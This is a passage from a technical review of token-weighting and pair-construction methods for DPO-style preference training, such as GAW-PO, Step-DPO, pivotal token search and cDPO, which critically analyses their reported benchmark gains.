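| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B, harder training problems | 37.8 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 33.9 | 36.3 |

All five averages rose, but two of the benchmarks are very small. The 3-billion-parameter model's gain comes almost entirely from AMC, where its score rose from 35.0 to 47.5 percent, a difference of five questions out of 40. Its scores fell on the larger MATH500 and Olympiad sets.

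A larger gain in the probability of correct responses also does not always mean better reasoning. Removing every penalty from wrong responses raised those probabilities much more for many questions but lowered Qwen2.5 Math's average from 41.1 to 39.8, so the penalties help even when they apply to whole responses.

### GAW-PO: comparing gradients

Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, brought the idea to preference pairs. Instead of approximating a token's influence from the last layer, they compare gradients directly:

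1. They attach a small set of extra parameters to the frozen model, and use it only to measure gradients. A separate gradient for every token over all 7 billion parameters would cost too much.
2. For each chosen response, they add up the gradients of its tokens' log-probabilities, dividing each by $2(1-p)$. This undoes the scaling described above, so that the sum represents the whole response and not just its most surprising tokens. They also average these directions over the dataset.
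3. For each rejected token, they compute the gradient $g_t$ of its log-probability and take its inner product with the direction of its own chosen response and with the dataset's average. The larger of the two is the score $s_t$. A high score means that lowering this token would work against the chosen responses.
4. They turn the score into a weight, $w_t = \sigma\big(-s_t / \max_{t'} |s_{t'}|\big)$, where the maximum runs over the rejected response.
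5. They run DPO on the full model with these weights on the rejected tokens and a weight of 1 on every chosen token.

The weights are less extreme than the description suggests. Dividing by the largest score keeps the input to $\sigma$ between −1 and 1, so every weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Every token is therefore penalised, but less than in plain DPO, and the largest weight is at most 2.7 times the smallest. Tokens that the model predicts confidently have small gradients, so their weights are near 0.5.

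The shared prefix also no longer cancels out. It has a weight of 1 on the chosen side and less on the rejected side, so training raises its probability.

Computing the weights for about 209,000 pairs took 63 hours of GPU time, compared with 40 for a training run. The team needs to do it only once per dataset. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on a filtered version of its own preference data and tested it on 11 benchmarks, with three runs per method. The table shows the overall result, three of the four largest gains and all three losses:

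| Benchmark | DPO | GAW-PO |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 | 41.02 | 41.99 |
| BBH (varied reasoning puzzles) | 45.45 | 49.81 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 21.36 | 24.78 |
| MATH | 68.69 | 70.35 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.33 | 7.95 |
| Omega (mathematics) | 12.27 | 11.60 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 33.26 | 29.76 |

BBH and LiveCodeBench account for almost three quarters of the difference in the average. A more serious problem is that GAW-PO ran at a learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-5}$, five times the rate for DPO. In a later experiment, both methods used the higher rate and performed similarly at large values of $\beta$, including the 0.1 used for this table. The lead of 0.97 points may therefore be due more to the learning rate than to the weights.

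That later experiment is the stronger evidence for the method. Dutulescu and colleagues lowered $\beta$ in steps from 0.2 to 0.002. Plain DPO did best near 0.02 and lost almost all its performance at 0.002, while GAW-PO kept improving and reached 47.82, higher than DPO at any setting. A smaller $\beta$ makes training more aggressive because the gap between the log-ratios must grow larger before the pair's common weight shrinks. For that weight to fall to 1 percent of its maximum, the gap has to reach about 46 at $\beta = 0.1$ and about 2,300 at $\beta = 0.002$, so the penalty on correct tokens lasts longer at the smaller value.

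### Is it the choice of tokens that helps?

Since every GAW-PO weight is below 1, the method might work only because it penalizes rejected tokens less. Two controls tested this at $\beta = 0.002$. One gave every rejected token the same weight, 0.489, the average of the learned weights. The other drew each weight at random between 0 and 1.

| Benchmark | GAW-PO | Uniform weights | Random weights |
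|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 | 47.82 | 45.73 | 44.46 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 75.35 | 62.40 | 53.88 |
| BBH | 67.79 | 64.96 | 63.96 |
| Average of the four mathematics benchmarks | 30.8 | 31.0 | 31.0 |

Halving the penalty throughout the rejected response prevents most of the collapse. Under plain DPO, the margin stays the same if both responses lose equal amounts of log-probability, so both can fall together without raising the loss. With a weight of 0.489 on the rejected side, an equal fall shrinks the margin and raises the loss. Lowering both then reduces the loss only if the rejected response's log-probability falls more than twice as much as the chosen one's.

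The choice of tokens adds another 2.1 points on average over uniform weights, and more than half of that gain comes from HumanEval+. Good and bad programs share a lot of exact structure, which may be why token selection matters for code. It made no measurable difference in mathematics. This weakens the case that gradient weights protect correct reasoning, since worked solutions are the most familiar example of local errors among correct steps.

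In the three rejected responses shown in an appendix, the weights follow the error rather than the point where the responses first differ. In a question about flight times, the rejected response first differs from the chosen one at an opening code marker, which no instruction forbids, and the marker gets a low weight. The same marker gets a high weight in another example, where the prompt forbids anything except the data itself. In a chemistry answer, "acid" has a low weight where it is right and a high one where it is wrong. The weights also tend to be higher where an error begins than on the tokens that complete it. But three examples are too few to show how often this happens, and none of them is a long calculation with a slip in the middle.

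### When other responses offset the penalty

There is a good objection to all this worry. If a model writes its own training responses, its correct steps appear in successful responses too, and training raises them there. The algebra supports the objection more strongly than one might expect. Draw correct and wrong responses independently from the current model, whose success rate is $V_0$, and subtract the average gradient of the wrong ones from that of the correct ones:

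$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y) \mid \text{correct}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y) \mid \text{wrong}\big] = \frac{\nabla V_0}{V_0\,(1-V_0)}$$

The right-hand side is the gradient of the log-odds of success. At the start of DPO, every pair has the same weight, so the average update raises the chance of a correct answer, even though it penalizes every token of every wrong response.

In the pencil problem, 72 of 100 responses that begin "Let's find the total: 3 × 12 =" succeed, and all of those continue with 36. Of the 28 failures, 18 also continue with 36 and go wrong later, and 10 continue with 34. An average chosen response pushes 36 up by 0.10. Averaged over all failures, those that contain 36 push it down by 0.06, but those that contain 34 push it up by 0.32, because a penalty on 34 moves probability to its alternatives. The correct step gains overall, and would gain even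 without the successful responses.

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on its wrong responses, penalizing each one in full. Its accuracy on MATH rose from 63.2 to 75.7 percent, close to the 76.3 percent it reached with GRPO. Training only on correct responses gave 74.1 percent. By the paper's definitions, training on wrong responses minimizes the probability of a wrong response, while training on correct responses maximizes the probability of a correct one. Those probabilities add to 1, so the exact gradients are identical, and the differences in results must come from limited samples and training details.

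The offset works less well with limited samples, because it is exact only when several responses pass through the same text, and long responses soon diverge. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, proved that GRPO in effect gives the tokens of a shared opening the average reward of the responses that share it, provided that the model is updated once per batch and the loss weights all tokens equally. Tokens that only one response contains get only that response's reward. In training with groups of six responses, all but 12 of 6,700 groups had some shared opening, but a single shared token is enough to count, so this doesn't show that the offset covers much of each response. The shared portion grew as training went on.

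Training can make a shared opening less likely by chance, even when it begins the best response. In one example, three of six responses share their first three tokens. Those three have rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and the other three have 0.5 each. The shared tokens therefore average 0.33, below the group average of 0.42, so training lowers their probability even though they begin the response with the highest reward. After the shared opening, the offset to the penalty on correct steps depends on the model treating similar steps in different contexts alike. Deng and colleagues' measurements, which use fresh responses from the model itself, show that this offset does not always happen within one update.

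The guarantee no longer holds when the responses come from a source other than the model being trained. In the Olmo 3 data, a much smaller model wrote the rejected responses, and its wording of a correct step may never appear in the chosen ones. Fixed pairs that the model wrote itself also go out of date, because the model changes as it trains.

In *TTPO* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), training deliberately removes part of the offset. The model trains on test problems without answers, writing 64 responses to each and treating the most common answer as correct. Responses that agree with the majority serve as examples in a separate loss, which moves the model towards the predictions it makes when given the majority answer. Responses that disagree get a GRPO penalty. On AIME 2026, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's majority answer was wrong for about 85 percent of problems. In those cases,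 about 21 percent of the responses that disagreed with it were correct, so the penalty applied to entirely correct solutions.

To limit the damage, the team masks the penalty on half the tokens in each disagreeing response, keeping it on tokens that were improbable at points where the model was otherwise fairly certain. Removing this mask lowered accuracy on three competition sets: from 46.5 to 45.4 percent on AIME 2026, from 31.6 to 29.5 percent on HMMT 2026 and from 54.7 to 50.0 percent on BRUMO 2025.

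Wang, Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties on correct steps when no successful response offsets those penalties. That is plausible with only about four penalized responses per problem, although wrong responses can offset each other, as in the pencil example. The mask also halves the number of penalized tokens, and they didn't compare it with a random mask or a uniformly weaker penalty. In the GAW-PO experiments, a uniformly weaker penalty accounted for most of the benefit.

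## Can pairs be built so that the divergence is the error?

Two independent responses to the same prompt usually diverge long before the error in one of them. A developer can narrow this gap by building pairs that share their text up to a chosen point. How much harmless text remains between that point and the error depends on how the developer picks the point and on what generates the text after it.

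### Branching at a random step

In *Step-Controlled DPO*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) start from solutions that reached the right answer. In a sample of 87 such solutions, they found errors in only 2 of 369 steps. They keep a solution up to a random step, then sample continuations from the model until one ends in a wrong answer. That continuation becomes the rejected response, and the original solution is the chosen one.

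To get more failures, they raise the temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax, so that unlikely tokens become more likely. They start at 1.1 for the first new step and add 0.05 per step, up to 1.4, because a high temperature from the start produced garbled text.

The loss covers only the text after the branch. This is equivalent to plain DPO, because the shared prefix cancels in the DPO loss, so any gain over plain DPO on other pairs must come from the data.

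The error can still come well after the branch. At a temperature of 1, the imaginary model from the pencil problem writes 26 for 36 − 8 about 17 percent of the time. This rises to only 19 percent at 1.1 and 24 percent at 1.4. In many pairs, therefore, the responses will differ in wording at the first new step, and the mistake will come some steps later.

Sampling the rejected response at a higher temperature also makes rare but harmless words more common on the rejected side, and adding pairs doesn't remove this bias. Suppose the model uses a harmless word 5 percent of the time and its usual alternative 95 percent. Among pairs that differ in this word, the rare word is on the rejected side in 57 percent of cases at a temperature of 1.1 and in 70 percent at 1.4.

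Lu and colleagues compared the method with plain DPO on about the same number of pairs:

| Starting model | GSM8K: DPO | GSM8K: step-controlled | MATH: DPO | MATH: step-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, their own fine-tuning | 79.0 | 80.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 |
| MetaMath Mistral 7B | 81.4 | 81.7 | 29.0 | 29.3 |
| MathCoder Mistral 7B | 78.3 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 43.3 |
| InternLM2 20B | 88.2 | 88.5 | 57.5 | 58.1 |

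All eight differences favour the new pairs, but four of them are 0.6 points or less. The MathCoder gap is also larger than it should be, because plain DPO scored higher there, at 79.2 and 42.9, with fewer than half as many pairs. Lu and colleagues add that the method is not very effective for code-only solutions.

### Measuring where to branch

In *GPO*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025) choose where to branch by measurement rather than at random. They split a response at line breaks, run four rollouts after each step, and pick the step that raises the success probability most. The model then writes new continuations from the end of that step, and a good and a bad one form a DPO pair.

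A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model trained this way scored 86.8 percent on MATH-500, against 82.4 percent with plain DPO, and also did better on the other six test sets. The choice of step mattered in a reinforcement learning variant, which scored 87.9 percent with the measured step and 79.9 percent with a random one. Ordinary reinforcement learning without branching scored 79.6 percent.

An improvement this large is surprising because the measurement is very noisy. With four rollouts, the standard error is 0.25 for an estimate near 0.5 and 0.35 for the difference between two such estimates. The largest apparent rise among a dozen steps will therefore often be due to chance. Still, the method's choice carries some signal. When 50 students were shown four candidate steps from each of five solutions and asked to name the most critical, between 44 and 88 percent picked the method's step,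 compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing.

The measured step also stays in both responses, so in the DPO version it is part of the shared prefix and drops out of the loss. The pair trains the model on what to do after a useful step. The two responses usually diverge at the first word or so after that step, and the mistake may be anywhere after the divergence.

In Contrastive Branch Policy Optimization (CBPO), the reinforcement learning method that compares several continuations of the same text, Wang and colleagues choose branch points by the model's uncertainty. They check a short window every 64 tokens and favour places where uncertainty is higher than at the start of the response. They rely on the adjustment for reward spread, described earlier, to correct for uncertainty that is only about wording.

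With the settings used, the adjustment changes the size of an update by at most 10 percent, so a branch whose continuations all end the same way keeps at least 90 percent of its credit. Removing the adjustment lowered the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by about 3 points for both models tested. About nine tenths of that loss came from two AIME competitions, where it amounts to four of the 60 problems.

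This kind of check adds little for preference pairs. A pair with one correct and one wrong continuation already shows that either outcome was possible at the branch, but it doesn't show which later token determined the outcome.

### Branching at the first false step

Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, put the branch at the mistake itself. The method has three stages:

1. Find the first false step, $s_k^l$, in a failed solution.
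2. Keep the correct steps before it, and obtain a correct next step, $s_k^w$, by sampling from there.
3. Apply DPO to these two steps and nothing else.

The margin is then

$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_k^w \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_k^w \mid x, s_{<k})} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_k^l \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_k^l \mid x, s_{<k})}\right]$$

In the pair with rejected A, both responses now begin "Let's find the total: 3 × 12 = 36." The loss compares 36 − 8 = 26 with, say, 36 − 8 = 28, so it penalizes neither "Let's" nor the correct multiplication.

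The responses can still differ in harmless wording before the error within the step. For example, the new step might read "That leaves 36 − 8 = 28", so the responses diverge at "That". If two samples differ at 6.8 percent of tokens, as in the earlier estimate, and the wrong number is the step's tenth token, about half of the pairs will diverge before reaching it.

This does less damage than it would with a divergence-point loss, because Step-DPO penalizes the whole step, which always includes the wrong number. If the same model writes both steps, the blame for wording should also average out over many pairs. The earlier log-odds calculation applies here too, with the chance of a correct step replacing the chance of a correct final answer.

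Lai and colleagues found that data the model generated itself worked better than data from people or GPT-4, because, they argue, text from other writers is unlike what the model would produce. A difference in writing habits between the two responses in each pair may also have contributed. Models with over 70 billion parameters gained nearly 3 points on MATH with 10,000 pairs and fewer than 500 training steps.

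The method depends on what counts as a false step. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses Step-DPO as a baseline but labels steps by sampling at least eight completions from each. Such labels measure whether the model can still succeed. As the coding-agent data showed, this often changes at a different place from the visible mistake.

The opposite problem arises when a reader marks the false step, because a poor plan can be free of errors. If rejected B had opened with a separate step, "Work box by box", a reader would have accepted that step. It would have stayed in the shared prefix, and training would never have compared it with a better plan. *CPL* (2024) makes the related criticism that correcting first errors explores too few routes to a solution. Xu, Mao and colleagues, in *Full-Step-DPO*, object that the method ignores every step except the first error.

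### Searching for a single token

The *Phi-4 Technical Report* describes pivotal token search, which works on single tokens. Phi-4's developers argue that comparing next-token probabilities means little once two texts have diverged, so the training signal should come from the first tokens after the split. This argument supports a divergence-point loss, but they built the pairs around tokens that clearly change the success probability $V$ instead of training on whichever token happened to differ first.

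Another reason they avoided whole responses is that a correct solution can contain a bad choice. In their example, a correct solution includes a token that the model gave a probability of only 0.12 and that made failure more likely. If this solution were the chosen response, plain DPO would strongly raise that token's probability.

The search estimates $V$ at the two ends of a segment. If the change is below a set threshold, it stops there. Otherwise, it splits the segment and examines both parts in the same way. A single token with a large enough change is pivotal.

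The table applies this to the first 16 tokens of rejected A, which end with the false 26. The threshold is 0.2, each split halves a segment, and the values of $V$ are the invented ones from earlier.

| Tokens | V before | V after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 0.70 | 0.15 | split |
| 1–8, "Let's" to "12" | 0.70 | 0.72 | stop |
| 9–16 | 0.72 | 0.15 | split |
| 9–12 | 0.72 | 0.80 | stop |
| 13–16 | 0.80 | 0.15 | split |
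| 13–14 | 0.80 | 0.80 | stop |
| 15–16 | 0.80 | 0.15 | split |
| 15, "=" | 0.80 | 0.80 | stop |
| 16, "26" | 0.80 | 0.15 | pivotal |

The search needs estimates at 6 positions, while a token-by-token scan would need 17. For a response of 1,024 tokens with one pivotal token and an otherwise flat $V$, the search needs 12 instead of 1,025. Making fewer comparisons also lowers the chance of a false alarm from noise.

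The pair then consists of the prompt plus the first 15 tokens, with "28" as the accepted continuation and "26" as the rejected one. Each side is a single token, so no harmless wording is left. The accepted token can come from rollouts the search already sampled at that position.

However, pivotal tokens are often not mistakes, according to the report. For rejected B, for example, the search would return "Per". In one of the report's examples, the model can cross-multiply an equation or multiply both sides by each denominator in turn. Both methods are valid, but this model succeeds more reliably when it cross-multiplies. The search therefore finds choices that hurt this particular model, which is arguably a better target than visible errors, though a different one.

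The search can also miss pivotal tokens, because it checks $V$ only at the ends of a segment. In rejected D, which has 31 tokens, two rounds of splitting produce a segment that runs from the false 26 to the last equals sign of the correction. $V$ is 0.80 before this segment and 0.75 after it, so the search stops there. It misses the drop of 0.65 at "26" and the rise of 0.60 at "No", and finds only the final "12".

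According to its developers, the search finds every pivotal token if the estimates are accurate and $V$ moves in nearly one direction over the solution. Models that often write "But wait" and recover will break the second condition. The search also returns nothing when $V$ falls in many small steps, similar to the gradual declines in most of Shen and colleagues' coding runs.

For Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, the team used about 250,000 examples, more than half of them multiple-choice questions. They kept only questions on which $V$ started between 0.2 and 0.8, since pivotal tokens are rare on very easy or very hard ones. A later round of DPO used about 850,000 full-length pairs. The team also tried each round alone:

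| Benchmark | Before DPO | One-token pairs only | Full-length pairs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 79.5 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 82.6 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 75.5 |
| ArenaHard (chat) | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |

Training on single tokens can improve a model, including on long mathematical solutions. But the table doesn't show that it beats plain DPO on the same data, because the full-length pairs had different prompts, some of their responses came from GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, and GPT-4o judged them partly on style.

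### Matching two programs from both ends

Programs offer another way to narrow down an error. If two programs begin and end with the same text, and one passes a set of tests while the other fails, the cause must lie in the middle. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focused-DPO*, build pairs on this principle:

1. The model writes ten programs and ten sets of tests for each problem, at a temperature of 1.5.
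2. A ranking algorithm like PageRank scores them together, so that a program ranks higher for passing highly ranked tests and a test ranks higher when highly ranked programs pass it.
3. The tests that the top program passes decide which of the other programs are correct.
4. From all pairs of a correct and a wrong program, the team selects one with a large gap in rank and a long shared beginning and end.

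The loss gives the middle double weight and drops the shared ending from the rejected side:

$$m = \beta\left(2\sum_{\text{middle}} a_t^w + \sum_{\text{ending}} a_t^w - 2\sum_{\text{middle}} a_t^l\right)$$

The middle can still contain harmless differences. If the wrong program also calls a variable "rest" where the correct one calls it "left", the middle stretches from the first use of that variable to the last. Selecting pairs with long shared text makes this less common.

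To check that the middle matters, Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly the presence of each part predicts that a program is correct. They used the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

| Part of the program | Found in correct programs | Found in wrong programs | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared beginning | 79% | 73% | 0.07 |
| Shared ending | 85% | 79% | 0.08 |
| Beginning plus the correct middle | 64% | 9% | 0.57 |
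| Beginning plus the wrong middle | 1% | 56% | −0.61 |

When the model continued from the correct middle, 90 percent of its programs passed, compared with 3 percent from the wrong middle. Much of this gap comes from how the team chose the pairs, because they looked for middles that separate good programs from bad ones, and the shared parts occur in both by definition. But the 3 percent pass rate also shows that the model almost never works around the mistake later, so in these programs success is lost at or near the place where the text goes wrong.

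Zhang and colleagues also report that a heavily trained model shows little preference between the correct and the wrong middle. They measured this by subtracting one probability from the other. A middle of many tokens has a tiny probability even when it is the model's most likely output, so the difference would be near zero whether or not the model had a preference.

The benchmark results, averaged here over the five models of about 7 billion parameters that they trained, favour the method:

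| Training | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2 | 65.8 | 21.6 |
| Plain DPO | 69.3 | 66.7 | 21.9 |
| DPO with a limit on drift at each token | 71.0 | 67.1 | 22.9 |
| Focused-DPO | 72.2 | 68.1 | 23.6 |

They also list Step-DPO as a baseline, with the same scores as plain DPO. Their version removes only the shared beginning and keeps everything after it, which, as they note, makes it equivalent to plain DPO. Lai and colleagues' original Step-DPO stops at the end of the false step, so this comparison doesn't test it.

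The separate parts of the design have small effects. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, putting the shared ending back on the rejected side lowered the HumanEval+ score from 87.8 to 86.6 percent, a difference of two problems out of 164. Marking the differences with an ordinary file-comparison tool instead gave 86.0. Raising the weight on the middle from 2 to 5 did much more harm, lowering the score to 76.8, below the 84.1 before training.

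### Editing a correct answer

The surest way to make the divergence the error is to introduce the error deliberately. Fodeh and colleagues do this in TAB-PO for information extraction, where a model reads a text and lists labelled phrases and the links between them in a fixed format. They take the correct output and change one decision, by giving a phrase the wrong label, deleting a record, adding a false one or altering a link. When the edit changes a label, the two responses differ only in that label.

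About 60 percent of the pairs imitate the model's own confusions. The team runs the model on held-out texts and counts how often it writes label $\tilde\ell$ where $\ell$ is correct. Labels that the model often gets wrong are more likely to be edited, and the replacement follows the same counts:

$$\Pr(\tilde\ell \mid \ell) = \frac{C(\ell, \tilde\ell) + \epsilon}{\sum_{\ell'} \left(C(\ell, \ell') + \epsilon\right)}$$

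The small constant $\epsilon$ leaves some chance for confusions that do not appear in the counts. Experts supplied the other 40 percent from ambiguities they had encountered while annotating.

DPO on very similar responses can lower the probability of both, so the loss adds a second term to DPO to protect the correct output. When the model gives a token in the correct output a probability below 0.87, this term pushes that probability up, as ordinary supervised training would. The term is an average over these tokens and has a weight of 0.5.

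They tested six models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on SciERC, a set of scientific abstracts, and on a private set of messages between patients and clinicians. The score is F1, which combines the share of a model's records that are correct with the share of correct records it finds. The table shows average gains over the supervised model.

| Task | Plain DPO | TAB-PO |
|---|---|---|
| Relations between phrases (abstracts) | +0.6 | +7.9 |
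| Phrases that refer to the same thing (abstracts) | +1.5 | +10.1 |
| Detailed labels (messages) | +0.4 | +6.3 |

The plain DPO runs probably used the same edited pairs. If so, placing the divergence exactly at the error did very little by itself, and most of the gain came from the protective term, which is closer to extra supervised training on the hard tokens than to assigning blame. A run with that term and no preference loss would show whether this is right.

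One result suggests that the runs also differed in other ways. When the team lowered the protection threshold from 0.87 to 0.25, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score for detailed labels fell from 78.1 to 48.6. Plain DPO, which has no protection, scored 70.7. If the runs were otherwise the same, weak protection should not score so much lower than none.

### What the constructions cost

| Method | How it finds the place | Main cost |
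|---|---|---|
| Step-Controlled DPO | at random | sampling continuations until one fails |
| GPO | four rollouts after every step | 1.8 times the data preparation, or 1.9 times the training time with reinforcement learning |
| CBPO | the model's uncertainty | no more than the 16 responses per problem that its baselines also use |
| Step-DPO | a judge reads the solution | the judging, plus a few new steps |
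| Pivotal token search | repeated splitting | 768 completions for one pivotal token in 1,024, at 64 rollouts per estimate |
| Focused-DPO | text matching | ten programs per problem, with tests to run on each |
| TAB-PO | the developer makes the edit | correct outputs from annotators, and one run over held-out texts |

Only Step-DPO needs someone to read the reasoning, and even that may be avoidable. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes OmegaPRM, which locates the first error by binary search. Editing takes the least work per pair once correct outputs exist.

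### Planted errors and the model's own

An edit is useful only if it resembles a mistake that the model would make. Suppose a developer changes the correct 28 in the pencil problem to 82, which the imaginary model almost never writes. Raising the logit of 28 by 0.1 and lowering that of 82 by 0.1 increases the probability of 28 from 83.3 to 84.7 percent. Lowering the logit of 26, the model's real mistake, instead of 82 increases the probability of 28 to 85.9 percent. Continued training on the edited pair can also reduce the loss by making 82 even less likely, while 26 remains nearly as likely.

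Edits work less well for worked solutions than for lists of records. Changing 36 to 34 in the chosen response gives "3 × 12 = 34. 36 − 8 = 28", in which the second step contradicts the first. A model that made this slip would normally carry the 34 forward. The developer would have to cut the response off right after the edit or let the model continue from there.

Edits based on realistic confusion counts can still be unrealistic, because the counts show which labels a model mixes up on average, and the replacement may be implausible in a particular sentence. Using the counts does seem to help a little. When Fodeh and colleagues replaced the errors based on them with rejected outputs from experts, the average F1 fell by 1.3 points on the abstracts and 0.8 on the messages.

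## How can training find the error in pairs that part early?

The pairs in many existing preference datasets were not built to branch at the error. To penalize the false 26 in rejected A but not the harmless text before it, a training method needs some evidence of where the error is. The easiest evidence to get is the text of the two responses.

### Matching words between the two responses

Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization*, lower the weight of any token that has a close match in the other response, to reduce DPO's opposing updates to shared words. Their method, AAO, compares the tokens' input embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token before it processes any context, and gives each token a score $S$ between 0 and 1 for its best match. The weight is then

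$$w = \begin{cases} (1-S)^2 & \text{if } S \text{ is above an upper threshold} \\ 1 & \text{if } S \text{ is between the thresholds} \\ 1+S & \text{if } S \text{ is below a lower threshold} \end{cases}$$

A small network sets the two thresholds during training. (As printed, the formula for $S$ gives every token a score of 1. The accompanying text suggests that the team scaled the similarities over all pairs of tokens, which avoids this.)

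An input embedding is the same wherever the token occurs, so a token that appears anywhere in the other response has a score of 1 and a weight of zero. The only words and numbers in rejected D that the chosen response lacks are "Let's", "26" and "No", so AAO would keep the penalty on a harmless opening, a slip that D later corrects, and the word that begins the correction. The chosen response contains "3 × 12", so AAO would remove the penalty from D's final 12, even though that 12 makes the answer wrong. Dutulescu and colleagues make the same criticism with an example in which a wrong operand, 2, counts as shared because the chosen response uses a 2 elsewhere.

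AAO beat DPO by up to 8.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 15.0 on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark. Some of this gain may come from extra supervised training rather than from matching. The loss that trains the threshold network includes the log-probability of the chosen response, so if its gradient also reaches the language model, it trains the model to imitate that response.

Matching the words in order would avoid the mistake in D, because the final 12 would line up with the chosen response's 14. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) matches in order, using edit distance. But first, GPT-4 corrects the rejected response, with the chosen one as a guide, so that the two texts being compared are similar. From A, this would give "Let's find the total: 3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 8 = 28. 28 / 2 = 14." This corrected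 version replaces the chosen response, so the rejected response differs from it only in the two 26s and the 13.

Their loss gives extra weight to the tokens that differ, and the less probable a token is under the model, the more weight it gets. This puts most of the penalty on the start of an error, because the first token of a wrong passage in the rejected responses usually had a low probability. The tokens after it had higher probabilities because they fit what came before. In an unedited pair like B, the two responses follow different plans, so there is no natural way to line up their steps.

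Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, give matching tokens more weight, the reverse of what AAO does. They argue that whatever two responses have in common is probably what matters for the question, much as the most common answer among several attempts is probably right. Their method, OTPO, compares hidden vectors from the model's last layer, which do depend on context. It matches the tokens of one response to those of the other in the way that minimizes the total distance between their vectors, and a token's weight is the total amount matched to it. The weights in each response add up to the length of the shorter response.

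For rejected A, this would raise the penalty on the correct step 3 × 12 = 36, because the chosen response has the same step in nearly the same context. It would also raise the reward for that step on the chosen side, so the two larger updates would still partly cancel.

Llama 3 8B Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 53.4 percent on AlpacaEval 2 when trained with OTPO, compared with 48.1 percent with DPO. But uniform weights with the same totals gave 52.6 percent, so about 85 percent of the gain came from balancing the lengths of the two responses. The choice of tokens added less than a percentage point. AAO and OTPO treat shared words in opposite ways and both beat DPO on this benchmark, so a higher score there is poor evidence that a method's weights find errors.

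### Contrasting a good model with a bad one

A wrong number should be more common in failed solutions than in correct ones. Lin and colleagues, whose measurements of critical tokens appeared earlier, built a training method called cDPO on this idea. They sample 64 solutions to each problem and train two copies of the model. The positive copy learns from one correct solution per problem. The negative copy learns from wrong solutions, chosen to cover the most common wrong answers. Each token of a rejected response then gets a score

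$$s_t = \frac{P^+(y_t)^{1+c}\,/\,P^-(y_t)^{c}}{\sum_v P^+(v)^{1+c}\,/\,P^-(v)^{c}}$$

where $P^+$ and $P^-$ are the two copies' next-token probabilities after the same text, the sum runs over the vocabulary, and $c$ is 1 in their experiments. The score is low for tokens that the negative copy favours and the positive copy doesn't. The rejected token's weight in the DPO loss is $1-s_t$, and every chosen token keeps a weight of 1.

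What the score measures becomes clearer in an ideal case, in which the two copies have learned exactly how the original model writes when it succeeds and when it fails. By Bayes' rule, $P^+(v)$ is then proportional to $\pi(v)\,V_v$ and $P^-(v)$ to $\pi(v)\,(1-V_v)$, where $V_v$ is the success probability after token $v$. With $c = 1$ the score becomes

$$s_t \propto \pi(y_t)\,\frac{V_{y_t}^2}{1-V_{y_t}}$$

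The table applies this original calculation to the pencil problem, using the invented success probabilities from earlier.

| Token | Also in the chosen response? | Ideal cDPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's" in D | no | 0.48 |
| "36" after 3 × 12 in D | yes | 0.00 |
| "26" in D | no | 1.00 |
| "No" in D | no | 0.00 |
| Final "12" in D | yes | 1.00 |
| "Per" in B | no | 1.00 |

The ideal weights penalize D's final error but not its correction. They also penalize "Per", which isn't false but lowers the chance of success. The exception is "Let's", a harmless opening that keeps about half its penalty. Because "First" is just as good an opening and the scores of all possible tokens must add up to 1, neither can score near 1. The method therefore still penalizes harmless wording wherever there are several good ways to continue.

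Real copies will be less accurate, especially after the point where a response can no longer succeed. No correct solution continues from there, so the positive copy has no relevant examples and can only extrapolate.

Lin and colleagues estimate that the two copies need 0.002 percent of the computation of full rollouts on GSM8K, not counting the sampling of the solutions. They trained Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and DeepSeekMath 7B, with these average scores:

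| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 30.1 |
| DPO | 70.5 | 29.4 |
| DPO plus a supervised term on the chosen response | 75.4 | 32.3 |
| cDPO | 77.2 | 33.4 |

Adding a supervised term, which requires no search for errors, produced almost three quarters of cDPO's gain over DPO. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the two methods were only 0.4 points apart on GSM8K. The cDPO runs used twice the learning rate of the others to make up for weights below 1. The comparison also lacks a uniform-weight control like the one for GAW-PO.

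Later work has done little to settle this. The main comparisons for OTPO and Se-DPO (a 2026 method described next) omit cDPO and use chat or summarization tasks, where errors are harder to locate.

### Credit that changes during training

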